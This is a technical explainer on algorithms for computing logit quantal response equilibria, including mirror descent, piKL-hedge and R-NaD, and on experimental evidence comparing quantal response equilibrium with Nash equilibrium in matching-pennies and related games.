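At λ = 0.1 it fails. Row's first reply is to play Heads 99% of the time, and Column's is to play it less than 1% of the time. The players then cycle through four pairs of near-certain choices: both Tails, then Row Tails and Column Heads, then both Heads, then Row Heads and Column Tails. Averaging over the cycle doesn't give the equilibrium, because each player's average is 50% Heads, while the equilibrium is 36% for Row and 31% for Column.

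The trouble is overshooting. Close to the equilibrium (p, q), each round of replies multiplies the error by about

3 √(p(1 − p) q(1 − q)) / λ.

This factor is 0.72 at λ = 1 and 6.7 at λ = 0.1, and it passes 1 near λ = 0.71. When λ is below 0.71, a small error by one player causes a larger one by the other. The threshold stays the same if the players take turns.

### Tracing the branch from uniform play

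Gambit, a free software package for game theory, computes logit equilibria by following the principal branch, a curve of equilibria that starts at uniform play. It takes a small step along the curve, corrects the result until it satisfies the equilibrium equations again, and repeats.

The first step in Heads and Tails is easy to do by hand. When λ is large, the equilibrium is roughly p = 0.5 + 0.125/λ and q = 0.5 − 0.125/λ. At λ = 2, these formulas give 0.563 and 0.438, which the correction step changes to the true values of 0.534 and 0.425. Path-following methods treat λ as another unknown because the branch of equilibria can turn back in λ.

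Turocy (2016) recommends this method in *Doing statistical game theory*, a tutorial on Gambit, and says of people who use repeated replies instead, "do not listen to them". Repeated replies do work for Heads and Tails at λ = 1, but they give no warning of where they will stop working. To get an anchored equilibrium, we can add the bonus λ log τ(a) to each payoff, with λ fixed at the value we want, and trace the adjusted game's branch down to that value.

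The drawback is that this method scales poorly to larger games. Turocy put the practical limit for fitting a logit equilibrium to data at perhaps 100 strategies in total. Sokota and colleagues used Gambit to check their own results and found that it struggled even with Leduc poker, a toy game played with six cards.

### Regret and the Hedge algorithm

Larger games need a method that only asks how well each action would have done. Hedge is the standard one. A player keeps a running total S(a) of what each action would have earned in every round so far, and plays

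π(a) ∝ exp(η S(a)),

where the learning rate η sets how strongly the totals affect play. Using regrets instead of totals gives the same policy. An action's regret is its total minus what the player actually earned, and that second term is the same for every action, so it cancels.

Low regret matters because of a short calculation. Suppose Row and Column play many rounds. Let p̄ and q̄ be their average policies and ū Row's average payoff. Per round, Row's regret for not having played the best single policy is max u(p′, q̄) − ū, and Column's is ū − min u(p̄, q′). When we add them, ū cancels and leaves

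max over p′ of u(p′, q̄) − min over q′ of u(p̄, q′),

which is the exploitability of the average policies. If both players' regret per round goes to zero, their averages therefore approach a Nash equilibrium, even if the policies they are using at any given moment keep circling around it.

Hedge has a weaker guarantee outside two-player zero-sum games. The distribution of joint play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action while the others' actions were still drawn from that distribution. The players' average strategies, taken separately, need not form an equilibrium.

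### piKL-hedge

Jacob and colleagues added the anchor to Hedge and called the result piKL-hedge. In round t, a player uses

π_t(a) ∝ exp( [η S(a) + tλη log τ(a)] / (1 + tλη) ),

where S(a) covers the rounds before t. After many rounds the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, and the policy is close to τ(a) exp(average payoff of a / λ). This is the anchored reply to the opponents' average play so far. In early rounds the extra 1 pulls the policy toward uniform play, which prevents a violent reaction to the first few results.

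Working through three rounds by hand shows how the algorithm behaves. In this example, Row's anchor plays Heads 80% of the time, Column's anchor plays Heads half the time, and λ = η = 1. The real algorithm samples an action for each player in each round, but to avoid randomness, each player here learns the average payoff of every action against the other's current policy.

In round 1 there are no past payoffs to count, so Row's odds of playing Heads are the square root of the anchor's 4 to 1, or 2 to 1, and Column plays Heads and Tails with equal probability. Against Column's round 1 strategy, Heads would have earned Row 0.5 more than Tails. Against Row's, Heads would have earned Column 1 less than Tails. In round 2 Row's log-odds of playing Heads are therefore (0.5 + 2 log 4)/3 = 1.09, and Column's are −1/3.

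| Round | Row plays Heads | Column plays Heads | Row's average so far | Column's average so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | 50.0% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 74.9% | 41.7% | 70.8% | 45.9% |
| 3 | 77.3% | 36.3% | 73.0% | 42.7% |
| 10 | 78.0% | 25.7% | 76.7% | 32.7% |
| Equilibrium | 74.4% | 22.6% | 74.4% | 22.6% |

The final answer is each player's average policy over all rounds. In this example, the average is a poor choice for Column at first because it still includes the early coin tosses, and after 100 rounds the averages are about 76% and 24%. But the convergence proof applies to the average. The regret calculation also works for anchored payoffs, since the KL penalty on an average policy is never more than the average of the penalties. Jacob and colleagues prove a log T bound on regret, so regret per round goes to zero and the averages converge to the anchored equilibrium of a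 two-player zero-sum game.

In Diplomacy, which has seven players, the program runs piKL-hedge on the sampled orders every turn. It takes the payoff of each combination of orders from a neural network trained on human games, then plays its own average policy. Each player's regret still vanishes, but low regret no longer guarantees an equilibrium.

### Magnetic mirror descent

Sokota and colleagues' method, magnetic mirror descent (MMD), has no need of averages. In each round it maximises the payoff minus two penalties, one for distance from the magnet τ and one for distance from the current policy π:

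Σ π′(a) u(a) − λ KL(π′‖τ) − (1/η) KL(π′‖π).

The first penalty belongs to the game being solved. The second only slows the player down, and it disappears at the equilibrium, where the policy stops moving. The solution is

π_next(a) ∝ [π(a) τ(a)^(λη) exp(η u(a))]^(1/(1+λη)).

In MMD's update, the new log-odds between two actions are a weighted average of the current log-odds and those of the anchored reply, with weight λη/(1 + λη) on the reply. Naive repeated replies put all the weight on the reply. The piKL-hedge policy follows the same rule with a weight that shrinks roughly like 1/t. MMD doesn't overshoot because its weight is small, and it doesn't slow down over the rounds because the weight is constant.

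The steps have to be small enough. In a two-player zero-sum game where each player moves once, Sokota and colleagues prove convergence if η ≤ λ/L², where L is the largest payoff in absolute value. The combined KL divergence of the equilibrium from the current policies then falls by a factor of at least 1 + λη per round. Mathematicians call this exponential decrease in error linear convergence.

In Heads and Tails, L is 2. At λ = 1, the largest permitted step is 0.25, and cutting the divergence a thousandfold takes at most 31 rounds. At λ = 0.1, the largest step is 0.025, and the same reduction takes at most about 2,770 rounds. Both the step and the pull toward the reply shrink with λ, so reducing λ tenfold raises the bound roughly a hundredfold.

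The condition is cautious. Ota, Osa and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, study the same update with a uniform magnet and prove convergence when

λ(λ + 2/η) > ‖R‖²/4,

where ‖R‖ is the spectral norm of the payoff table, the most by which it can stretch a vector. For Heads and Tails this is also 2, so at λ = 0.1 the new condition permits steps up to 0.20, eight times the old limit. Working out the stability of the update directly puts the real limit near 0.46. The price is that the 2026 proof is local and covers only players who start near the equilibrium, while the earlier one works from any starting point. Ota and colleagues also tested matching pennies, where one player wins 1 if two coins match and loses 1 otherwise. With η = 1, the policies converged at λ = 0.5 and oscillated without end at λ = 0.3, on either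 side of the predicted boundary.

A similar result exists for the preference games used to train language models. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) proves that a closely related update multiplies the divergence by at most 1 − ηβ per step, where η is the step size and β is the weight on the KL penalty, provided η is at most 4β/(1 + 4β²). At β = 0.1, the largest allowed step size is about 0.38, which reduces the divergence by at least 3.8% per step. The proof uses exact preference probabilities, which a developer can only estimate.

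### Games with several moves

Sokota and colleagues' proof extends to longer games if we write policies in sequence form, which lists the probability that a player makes each sequence of their own moves. The average payoff is then linear in each player's list, as it is in a one-move game, and a suitably weighted entropy replaces the ordinary one. The result is a logit equilibrium over whole plans.

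Programs for large games usually store a policy for each decision point instead, estimate the value of each action there, and apply the update locally. If this process converges with a uniform magnet, the result is an agent QRE, but Sokota and colleagues have no proof that it will converge. In their experiments, with η set to a tenth of λ, the local version converged in all four small games they tried, including Leduc poker, which has 9,300 non-terminal histories. In Leduc, it reached an exploitability of 0.08 in fewer than 1,000 iterations, while an earlier regularised method reached that level after 200,000.

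Games in which players alternate and see everything are easier because the policies for the last moves can converge first. Ota and colleagues prove convergence for such games when their length is limited. Near the end of the game the payoffs are fixed, so the policies there converge, which fixes the values one move earlier, and so on back to the start. In their test on a toy counting game with seven positions, the policies near the winning position did converge first.

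Kubicek and colleagues report that Kalogiannis and Farina have proved convergence for policies stored by decision point in hidden-information games too. Kubicek and colleagues' own bounds on how far a policy can drift still apply only to one-move games and the sequence form.

### Resetting the reference to reach a Nash equilibrium

Every method so far stops at an anchored equilibrium. Someone who wants a Nash equilibrium can lower λ during the run or move the reference, as R-NaD does with its periodic resets. Between resets, R-NaD learns in a modified game, where the reward for each move is

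reward − λ log(π(a)/τ(a)) + λ log(π′(b)/τ′(b)),

where a is the player's own action, b the opponent's, and π′ and τ′ the opponent's policy and reference. On average the first log term is the player's KL penalty. The second hands the player whatever penalty the opponent incurs, which keeps the game zero-sum.

Here are the first five rounds in Heads and Tails at λ = 1, with a uniform starting reference and each anchored game solved exactly.

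| Games solved | Row plays Heads | Column plays Heads | KL of Nash from current policies | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.113 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 52% | 36% | 0.074 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 47% | 27% | 0.051 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 40% | 23% | 0.036 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 33% | 23% | 0.025 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 29% | 26% | 0.018 | 0.17 |

The policies spiral toward a probability of one third for each action. The divergence falls every round, as Yu and colleagues prove it must, but exploitability rises between the fourth round and the fifth. Stopping at an arbitrary moment may therefore leave a policy more exploitable than it was one reset earlier.

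DeepNash used R-NaD with neural networks to reach human expert level at Stratego, a board game in which players hide the identities of their pieces. A later program, Ataraxos, became superhuman, which Holeček and Lisý credit to MMD.

### What remains unproved

Recent papers disagree about whether these algorithms are known to converge when the magnet or λ changes. Kubicek and colleagues write that they reach a Nash equilibrium, in one-move games and in the sequence form, if the magnet slowly follows the policy or λ gradually falls. Holeček and Lisý know of no convergence results for MMD with a switched magnet or a falling λ. Much of the disagreement arises from differences in how completely the program solves each anchored game before changing the magnet or λ.

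Yu and colleagues' proof covers MMD with resets if it solves each anchored game exactly, and R-NaD has a similar guarantee. Neither proof establishes how many rounds are needed. *Adaptively Perturbed Mirror Descent for Learning in Games* (2023) proves a stronger result for a related method that replaces its reference after a fixed number of updates, whether or not it has solved the current game. With exact payoffs and a small enough learning rate, the policy itself converges. Yu and colleagues give the rate as (log T)/√T.

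Convergence is harder to prove for the versions that Sokota and colleagues ran. In one, the magnet trailed behind the policy at every step, and in another, λ and the step size fell during learning. On small games, both matched or beat CFR, a standard regret-based algorithm for poker, but its faster variant CFR+ beat both. Lowering λ only after solving the game accurately at each value leads to a Nash equilibrium, since exploitability goes to zero with λ. Sokota and colleagues offer no proof for schedules that lower λ sooner.

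Neural networks weaken all of these guarantees. Yu and colleagues' practical program, NashPG, estimates payoffs from sampled games, penalises divergence at each decision point and resets after a fixed number of updates. They say it has no formal guarantee. R-NaD also lacks one in practice, because its proof assumes exact solutions.

### How the methods perform in larger games

Holeček and Lisý (2026) compared R-NaD with fixed-magnet MMD on two games too large for exact exploitability calculations: Goofspiel, a bidding game with 13 cards, and Battleship on a 5 × 5 board. They trained ten opponents against each side of each finished policy and added up the best results. Stronger opponents might have exploited the policies more, so the figures are lower bounds. The table also includes versions that learned a model of the game and trained inside it. The ranges are plus or minus two standard deviations.

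| Method | Goofspiel | Battleship |
|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.73 ± 0.08 | 1.02 ± 0.15 |
| R-NaD | 0.36 ± 0.29 | 1.16 ± 0.18 |
| MMD with learned model | 0.76 ± 0.08 | 0.82 ± 0.16 |
| R-NaD with learned model | 0.17 ± 0.14 | 1.17 ± 0.26 |

R-NaD did better in Goofspiel, and MMD did better in Battleship once it used the learned model. Holeček and Lisý used one generic setting for MMD in every game, so some of its deficit in Goofspiel may come from a λ that didn't suit the game.

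The choice of λ matters. On Kuhn and Leduc poker, Yu and colleagues found that MMD, R-NaD and NashPG all did worst when λ was very small or very large. With too little regularisation, noise in the estimates disrupted learning. With too much, MMD stopped far from a Nash equilibrium, and R-NaD and NashPG, which use resets, ran out of time before converging.

In direct matches, NashPG beat R-NaD by an average of 0.16 per game at Liar's Dice and 0.10 at two-player Texas hold'em. It had a clear lead over MMD only at hold'em (0.11). R-NaD's weakness seems to come from the rule it uses to update the network between resets. When Yu and colleagues replaced that rule with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, R-NaD closed most of the gap to NashPG in the larger games but sometimes did worse in the smallest ones.

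For board games without hidden information, Ota and colleagues built a program on the two-penalty update and trained it without tree search. Averaged over five games, including 9 × 9 Go and Othello, it won half its matches against fixed opponents after 75 million simulated positions. The best competing program, a version of AlphaZero designed to need less search, needed 300 million to reach the same win rate. The settings were λ = 0.03 and η = 10, which would fail the one-move condition in matching pennies by a wide margin. They presumably work here because the players alternate turns. Removing the entropy term made play almost deterministic and worsened results in all five games.

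Nearly all of this theory covers only two-player games. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) applied R-NaD to Liar's Poker with more than two players, where its convergence guarantee doesn't hold. Using the two-player reward unchanged breaks the zero-sum property, because each player would collect every opponent's penalty in full. One of the two versions in that paper restores this property by dividing the opponents' terms by the number of opponents.

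## Does quantal response equilibrium explain laboratory choices better than Nash equilibrium?

The methods in the last section start from a chosen λ and find the equilibrium. Researchers who study laboratory games instead record what people did, then look for the λ whose logit QRE gives those choices the highest probability. In a game with a single Nash equilibrium, the candidates include λ = 0, which gives that equilibrium, so the fitted QRE can't do worse than Nash on the data used to fit it. The useful questions are how much better it fits and whether the same λ also fits other data.

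### People respond to their own payoffs

In 1995 Jack Ochs published an experiment on three games with the payoffs below. Row's payoff comes first, and X was 1, 4 or 9.

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays Up** | X, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Row plays Down** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Column is indifferent between Left and Right only if Row plays Up half the time, so Row's Nash probability of Up is 50% whatever X is. Column's Nash probability of Left is 1/(1 + X), which is 20% at X = 4 and 10% at X = 9. In *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2002), sixteen people played each game for more than 50 rounds, keeping the same role and facing randomly chosen opponents.

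People playing as Row chose Up more often when X was larger, which economists call an own-payoff effect. Nash equilibrium rules this effect out, but QRE predicts it for the same reason that a noisy Row favors the bigger prize in Heads and Tails.

McKelvey and Palfrey fitted the logit QRE to the game with X = 4, estimating one λ for both players in each block of rounds. Bland and Turocy reproduced the estimates, which the table gives with precision converted to λ. Payoffs are in 1982 US cents, so Row's large prize is worth 1.11. The last two columns give the average negative log probability of a pair of choices, one by Row and one by Column. Lower is better, and predicting every choice with probability one half would score 1.386.

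| Rounds | Up, observed | Left, observed | Fitted λ | Up, fitted | Left, fitted | QRE score | Nash score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 52.7% | 36.6% | 0.54 | 61.5% | 38.3% | 1.365 | 1.424 |
| 17–32 | 57.3% | 39.3% | 0.64 | 61.0% | 40.5% | 1.356 | 1.461 |
| 33–48 | 61.0% | 30.2% | 0.30 | 61.4% | 30.1% | 1.281 | 1.335 |
| 49–52 | 45.5% | 28.5% | 0 | 50.0% | 20.0% | 1.311 | 1.311 |

In rounds 33–48, QRE fits both players' choice frequencies to within half a percentage point. In the first block, it misses Row's frequency by almost nine points, and it fits better than Nash equilibrium mainly because Column played Left far more often than the Nash probability of 20%. Nash equilibrium predicts choices less accurately than a 50–50 guess in the first two blocks.

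The size of QRE's advantage over Nash depends on how many choices the data contain. McKelvey and Palfrey reported a log-likelihood of −1747 for the first block, while Turocy got −2796 from the same fit and couldn't explain the difference. Both totals equal about −1.365 per pair of choices if the first covers 1,280 choices per role and the second covers 2,048. With 1,280, QRE's log-likelihood is about 75 higher than Nash's, much more than one extra parameter should add by chance. This comparison assumes that the choices are independent, which is generous because only eight people in each role made all of them.

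### The last four rounds

The fitted λ of zero doesn't really show that people had learned to play the Nash equilibrium by the end. Row plays Up at least half the time in every logit QRE of this game, but people played it 45.5% of the time in the last block. No positive λ could match that, so the best available fit was the Nash end of the curve.

Bland and Turocy also tried a shortcut that many researchers use. They took the observed frequencies as given, calculated what each action would have earned against them, and fitted logit replies to those payoffs without solving for an equilibrium. Before conversion to cents, Up would have earned Row 1.14 on average and Down 0.72, yet Row chose Up less than half the time. Left would have earned Column 0.55 and Right 0.46, yet Column chose Left only 28.5% of the time. Because both players chose the worse action more often than the better one, the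 shortcut's best estimate is infinite noise, which is equivalent to coin tossing, whereas solving for the equilibrium makes the same four rounds look like perfect play.

Small samples make λ hard to estimate precisely even when the model is true. Turocy simulated 100 sets of 50 rounds from a logit QRE of this game with λ = 0.67. The middle half of the estimates fell between about 0.53 and 0.95, and some estimates were infinite.

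### Noise levels in other games

McKelvey and Palfrey also fitted quantal response equilibrium to games with more actions, including one designed by Barry O'Neill in which each player has four. Row wins 5 if both players choose the first action, or if they choose two different actions from the other three. Otherwise Row loses 5. In the Nash equilibrium, both players choose the first action 40% of the time and each of the others 20%. The fitted λ is about 0.77, again with payoffs in cents. At that λ, noise lowers the predicted frequency of the first action to 36% for Row and raises it to 43% for Column.

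In Amnon Rapoport and Richard Boebel's five-action game, the fitted λ is about 4. These numbers are easier to compare as shares of the gap between a player's best and worst payoffs. The share is about 8% in O'Neill's game, 35% in Rapoport and Boebel's, and between 27% and 57% in the first three blocks of Ochs's. People's choices were noisy in all three experiments, but the amount of noise had to be estimated separately each time.

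### The traveler's dilemma

Noise shifts play by several percentage points in matching pennies, but it can move claims from one end of the allowed range to the other in the traveler's dilemma. In that game, two players each name a claim, and the one with the lower claim takes a bonus from the other player.

Suppose claims can be any amount from 80 to 200 cents and the bonus is R. Let F(x) be the probability that the other player claims less than x, and f(x) the density at x. Raising a claim slightly above x earns one cent per cent if the other player claims more, which has probability 1 − F(x). But if the increase takes a player past the other's claim, that player pays the bonus instead of receiving it, a loss of 2R. The average payoff of a claim therefore changes at the rate

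u′(x) = 1 − F(x) − 2R f(x),

and the logit formula makes log f(x) change at the rate u′(x)/λ. With λ = 8, the solution has an average claim of about 183 when the bonus is 5 cents, and about 87 when it is 80. The Nash equilibrium has both players claiming 80 in either case.

Monica Capra and colleagues ran experiments on this game in 1999. Haile and colleagues credit them with showing that a single distribution of disturbances can account for how claims changed with the bonus. This is better evidence than a close fit in one game, because the researchers couldn't fit a separate distribution to each bonus.

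### Why fit in a single game can mean nothing

Haile and colleagues proved that QRE can match any play in a single game, as long as every action has positive probability. This holds if we assume only that the disturbances are independent across actions, or only that they have the same distribution for each action.

For example, suppose action A earns 1 on average and action B earns 2, but a player chooses A 90% of the time. To explain this, we need payoff disturbances that average zero but make A look better 90% of the time. Goeree and colleagues give easy-to-follow versions of both constructions.

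Suppose the disturbances are independent, B's is always zero, and A's is 2 with probability 0.9 and −18 with probability 0.1, so it averages zero. A's disturbed payoff is then 3 with probability 0.9, which is higher than B's 2, and −17 otherwise.

The same choice rates are possible with identically distributed disturbances. B's disturbance could be drawn uniformly from 0 to 20, with A's equal to B's plus 2, minus 20 if the total exceeds 20. A's disturbance is then also uniform from 0 to 20. It is larger than B's by 2 unless B's is above 18, in which case it is smaller by 18. This happens 10% of the time, so the player again chooses A 90% of the time. Subtracting 10 from both disturbances makes them average zero without changing any choice.

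In a game, the other players' observed play determines each action's average payoff. We can therefore construct disturbances for each player separately that make the observed policies quantal responses to one another. The general proof extends the constructions to any number of actions, and Haile and colleagues show that smooth distributions can replace the fixed values used here.

The theorem shows that the definition of QRE allows these disturbances, even though nobody would propose them before seeing the data. A good fit is therefore informative only under further assumptions.

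### How much the logit form rules out

Logit is one such assumption, and usually a strong one. When two players have two actions each, their possible choice probabilities fill a square, and the logit QREs with a common λ form one or more curves through it. With three actions each, the space has four dimensions, and most patterns of play are far from the curves.

In some games the curve happens to pass close to everything people are likely to do. Haile and colleagues point to a zero-sum game from McKelvey and Palfrey's own paper, with these payoffs to Row:

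| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | 15 | 0 | −2 |
| **A2** | 0 | −15 | −1 |
| **A3** | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The only Nash equilibrium is A3 against B3. A2 is a terrible choice if there is any real chance of B2, so a logit player almost never uses it once noise is moderate. That leaves A1 and A3, and varying λ can produce nearly any split between them in which A3 is at least as common. The same is true for Column. If people avoid the two terrible actions, as almost any theory would predict, one free parameter can fit the one remaining frequency. Haile and colleagues recommend computing the full range of QREs before judging a fit, which is sensible and takes little extra work in small games.

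### Regular QRE

Goeree and colleagues replied in 2005 by putting conditions on choice probabilities rather than on disturbances. In a regular QRE, every action has positive probability (interiority), and probabilities vary smoothly with average payoffs (continuity). Raising the payoff of one action while holding the others fixed makes that action more likely (responsiveness). An action with a higher average payoff is more likely than one with a lower average payoff (monotonicity). Logit satisfies all four conditions, as do many other formulas.

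Most of the restriction that regular QRE places on behavior comes from monotonicity, the requirement that players choose better-paying actions more often. In Ochs's game with X = 4, Up pays Row more than Down whenever Column plays Left more than 20% of the time, and Right pays Column more than Left whenever Row plays Up more than half the time. Every regular QRE must therefore have Row playing Up at least 50% of the time and Column playing Left between 20% and 50% of the time, a region that covers 15% of the possible combinations of choice probabilities. The first three blocks of Ochs's data fall inside this region. The last block falls short of it by 4.5 percentage points, but it covers only four rounds, so the shortfall may be sampling error.

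Goeree and colleagues studied a similar game in which a player who doesn't win loses 1. Regular QREs cover one sixth of the square when Row's large prize is 9 and one twelfth when it is 0. The two regions touch only at the point where both players choose each action half the time. Estimating a different noise level for each version still can't move the model's prediction from one region to the other.

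Responsiveness also predicts that when X rises, Row plays Up more and Column plays Left less. If Row played Up no more than before, Column would have no reason to play Left less. Up would then give Row a higher payoff than before, so Row would play it more, which contradicts the assumption.

This argument assumes that people respond to payoffs by the same rule in both games. Haile and colleagues state this assumption explicitly and derive further tests from it. If two games differ only in payoffs, we can rank a player's actions by how much their average payoffs rose from the first game to the second. For any number of actions taken from the top of this ranking, their total probability must not fall. They also propose removing some of a player's options in games where this leaves the opponents' behavior unchanged. Each remaining option should then be at least as likely as before.

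Even monotonicity, the property that better actions are chosen more often, can fail for disturbances that seem reasonable. Suppose three actions earn 1, 2 and 3, and the player judges the last two almost perfectly but judges the first with an error whose standard deviation is 10. The player picks the first action about 42% of the time, the third about 58%, and the second almost never, although the second earns more than the first. Goeree and colleagues give examples of this kind but know of no systematic evidence that people behave this way.

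### Where one noise level fails

McKelvey, Palfrey and Roberto Weber published experiments on four more matching pennies games in 2000. Row wins different prizes for Up against Left and Down against Right, while Column wins the same prize for either mismatch, so Row's Nash probability of Up is 50% in all four games. Every session had 12 people. The table averages the session results listed in Goeree and colleagues' 2002 paper and shows payoffs in cents.

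| Game | Row's prizes | Column's prize | Up, observed | Left, Nash | Left, observed | λ implied by Row | λ implied by Column |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 and 10 | 10 | 64% | 10% | 23% | 22 | 2.3 |
| B | 90 and 10 | 40 | 63% | 10% | 25% | 27 | 9 |
| C | 360 and 40 | 40 | 59% | 10% | 26% | 166 | 7 |
| D | 40 and 10 | 10 | 55% | 20% | 33% | 31 | 1.4 |

The averages are all consistent with a regular QRE. Comparing D with A also shows the predicted own-payoff effect, since players chose Up more often and Left less often when the prize for Up was larger. But the evidence from D is thin because it comes from only two sessions, with Up chosen 46% of the time in one and 64% in the other.

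The last two columns show that a single λ does not fit both players. Each column gives the λ that would make a player's choices a logit reply, calculated by dividing the payoff gap the player faced by the log-odds of the player's choices. Row looks roughly ten times as noisy as Column in game A, and the difference is larger in C and D. According to Haile and colleagues, McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber found that the logit QRE did not fit with the same λ for both roles, and they proposed a separate λ for each player.

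Using a separate λ for each player doesn't solve everything, because the implied λ also grows with the stakes. Multiplying Column's prize by four, from A to B, multiplies Column's implied λ by four. Multiplying Row's prizes by four, from B to C, multiplies Row's implied λ by six. If λ were a fixed amount of noise in cents, larger prizes would make choices more precise. At λ = 10, for example, the logit QRE has Row playing Up 69% of the time in B and 74% in C, but the observed rate fell slightly.

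### Risk aversion as a repair

In game A, a logit QRE with λ = 6 is about right for Column, predicting Left 22% of the time, but it predicts that Row plays Up 88% of the time. Subjects in Row's role played Up only 64% of the time. They seem to have responded to the 90-cent prize as if it were worth less than nine times the 10-cent prize.

Goeree and colleagues (2002) explain this by risk aversion. They replace a money payoff x with the utility x^(1−r), where r = 0 means the player cares only about the average payoff. At r = 0.43, their estimate for these four games, 90 cents is worth about 3.5 times as much as 10 cents, and multiplying all prizes by four multiplies their utility by only 2.2. With this change and a single noise level, the predicted play in B and C is almost the same, as it was in the data.

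They also designed a game in which no amount of noise could rescue the risk-neutral model. Each player has a safe action and a risky one, with payoffs in cents:

| | Left (safe) | Right (risky) |
|---|---|---|
| **Up (safe)** | 200, 160 | 160, 10 |
| **Down (risky)** | 370, 200 | 10, 370 |

In the Nash equilibrium, Row plays Up and Column plays Right with probability 53% each. In any QRE where players favor the better of two actions, Column must play Right at least half the time. To see why, let p be the probability of Up and s the probability of Right, and suppose s is below one half. Up earns Row 320s − 170 more than Down, which is then negative, so Row plays Up less than half the time. Right earns Column 170 − 320p more than Left, which is positive when p is below one half, so Column plays Right more than half the time, contradicting the assumption.

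People chose Right 35% of the time and Up 47%. Left was more common than Right in all six sessions, which would happen one time in 64 if Left and Right were equally likely to be the more common choice in each session. QRE with money payoffs clearly fails to explain this result, whatever its noise formula.

With risk aversion added, the model predicts Up 47% of the time and Right 35% of the time, exactly as people played. The estimates are r = 0.44 for risk aversion and 0.15 for noise, on a scale that sets the utility of 370 cents at 1. But the model has two adjustable parameters and the game has two frequencies to match, so this agreement is weak evidence by itself.

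Estimates from other games and from lottery choices are better evidence. Estimated separately, r is 0.42 for Ochs's three games and 0.43 for games A to D, very close to the 0.44 here. The people who played the safe-and-risky game also chose between pairs of lotteries with the same four prizes and no opponent, and those choices gave r = 0.31. With the noise level and r estimated from the lotteries, quantal response equilibrium predicts play in the game close to the observed frequencies, with no parameters fitted to the game itself.

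Two findings complicate this explanation. First, the noise estimates range from 0.010 to 0.150 across the three sets of games, and Goeree and colleagues can only speculate that differences in payoff scales, participants and procedures account for this. Second, r is just as high in Ochs's data, even though he paid people in lottery tickets toward a cash prize, a method meant to remove the effect of risk aversion. Goeree and colleagues conclude that the method failed, but r may instead reflect some other reason why people undervalue large prizes. A model in which players misweigh probabilities fits Ochs's data almost as well (a log-likelihood of −2075.1 against −2071.9), although its estimated weighting curve bends the opposite way from the one psychologists usually find.

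Risk aversion can't replace noise as the explanation for the own-payoff effect in Ochs's games, either. Column's payoff in these games is always 0 or 1, so Column is indifferent only if Row plays Up half the time, however risk-averse the players are. A Nash equilibrium with risk aversion therefore has no own-payoff effect.

### What a good fit shows

When a researcher estimates λ from the same choices the model then explains, the model is guaranteed to beat Nash, and a close match to the frequencies may be easy to get. A fairer test fixes λ beforehand, which we can do for Ochs's game by predicting each block with the λ fitted to the previous one. The scores are again average negative log probabilities.

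| Rounds | QRE, λ from the same rounds | QRE, λ from the previous block | Nash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17–32 | 1.356 | 1.357 | 1.461 |
| 33–48 | 1.281 | 1.304 | 1.335 |
| 49–52 | 1.311 | 1.339 | 1.311 |

QRE predicts choices clearly better than Nash in the second block. It also predicts better in the third, by about half the fitted version's margin, but worse in the short final block. So most of its early advantage over Nash reflects real predictive accuracy, at least for the same people playing the same game.

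Using a λ estimated in one game to predict play in another is harder. Haile and colleagues cite a formal test on auction data that rejected a fixed distribution of disturbances, and work by Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong in which a fixed distribution predicted poorly across games. Most studies estimate a new λ for each treatment. A good fit then supports the claim that people choose better actions more often and respond to the noise in one another's choices, provided the model could have failed to fit that game. But it can't be used to predict how noisy people's choices will be in a different game.

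## Which human choices does quantal response equilibrium miss?

Quantal response equilibrium (QRE) assumes that players choose better actions more often and that every player knows exactly how often the others make each choice. The own-payoff effects in matching pennies support noisy replies, but they are weaker evidence about beliefs. Several models keep the noise but drop the assumption of correct beliefs, so researchers can use them to see which assumption causes QRE's errors.

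### Why correct beliefs are a strong assumption

*M Equilibrium* (Goeree and Louis, 2018) quotes a behavioural economist who said, "I like the Q and the R but not the E." The paper illustrates the complaint with this game, in which Row's payoff comes first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Down** | 4, 5 | 3, 8 |

Down always gives Row a higher payoff than Up, and Right always gives Column a higher payoff than Left, so players who make no mistakes don't need beliefs about each other. A noisy Row's choices do depend on what Row expects Column to do, because Down is better by 3 if Column plays Left and by only 1 if Column plays Right. In the logit QRE at λ = 1, Column plays Left 7% of the time and Row plays Up 24% of the time. If Row thought Column was equally likely to play Left or Right, Row would play Up only 12% of the time.

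QRE thus makes stronger assumptions about players' beliefs than Nash equilibrium does in this game. Goeree and Louis point out that players would have to solve equations that have only approximate numerical solutions, which is odd for people whose defining trait is making mistakes. Players could learn these beliefs from experience instead of calculating them, but not the first time they play.

### Level-k and cognitive hierarchy

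In a level-k model, each person reasons a fixed number of steps. A level-0 player acts without predicting the others, usually by choosing at random. A level-1 player plays the best reply to level-0 play, a level-2 player plays the best reply to level-1 play, and so on. This is the same method of repeated replies that failed to find the equilibrium of Heads and Tails at low λ, but here the replies don't need to converge, because the model describes people who stop after a step or two.

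Quantal level-k replaces the best replies with logit replies. The table shows both versions for Heads and Tails.

| Level | Row's best reply | Column's best reply | Row plays Heads, λ = 1 | Column plays Heads, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (coin toss) | (coin toss) | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | Heads | Tails | 62% | 38% |
| 2 | Tails | Tails | 53% | 30% |
| 3 | Tails | Heads | 47% | 35% |
| Logit QRE | | | 52% | 36% |

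In a cognitive hierarchy, players respond to a mixture of all the levels below their own. Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong proposed a version with Poisson-distributed levels, so the average level is the only parameter. Quantal cognitive hierarchy adds logit noise. With λ = 1 and levels 0 and 1 equally common, a level-2 Row expects Column to play Heads 44% of the time and plays Heads 58% of the time.

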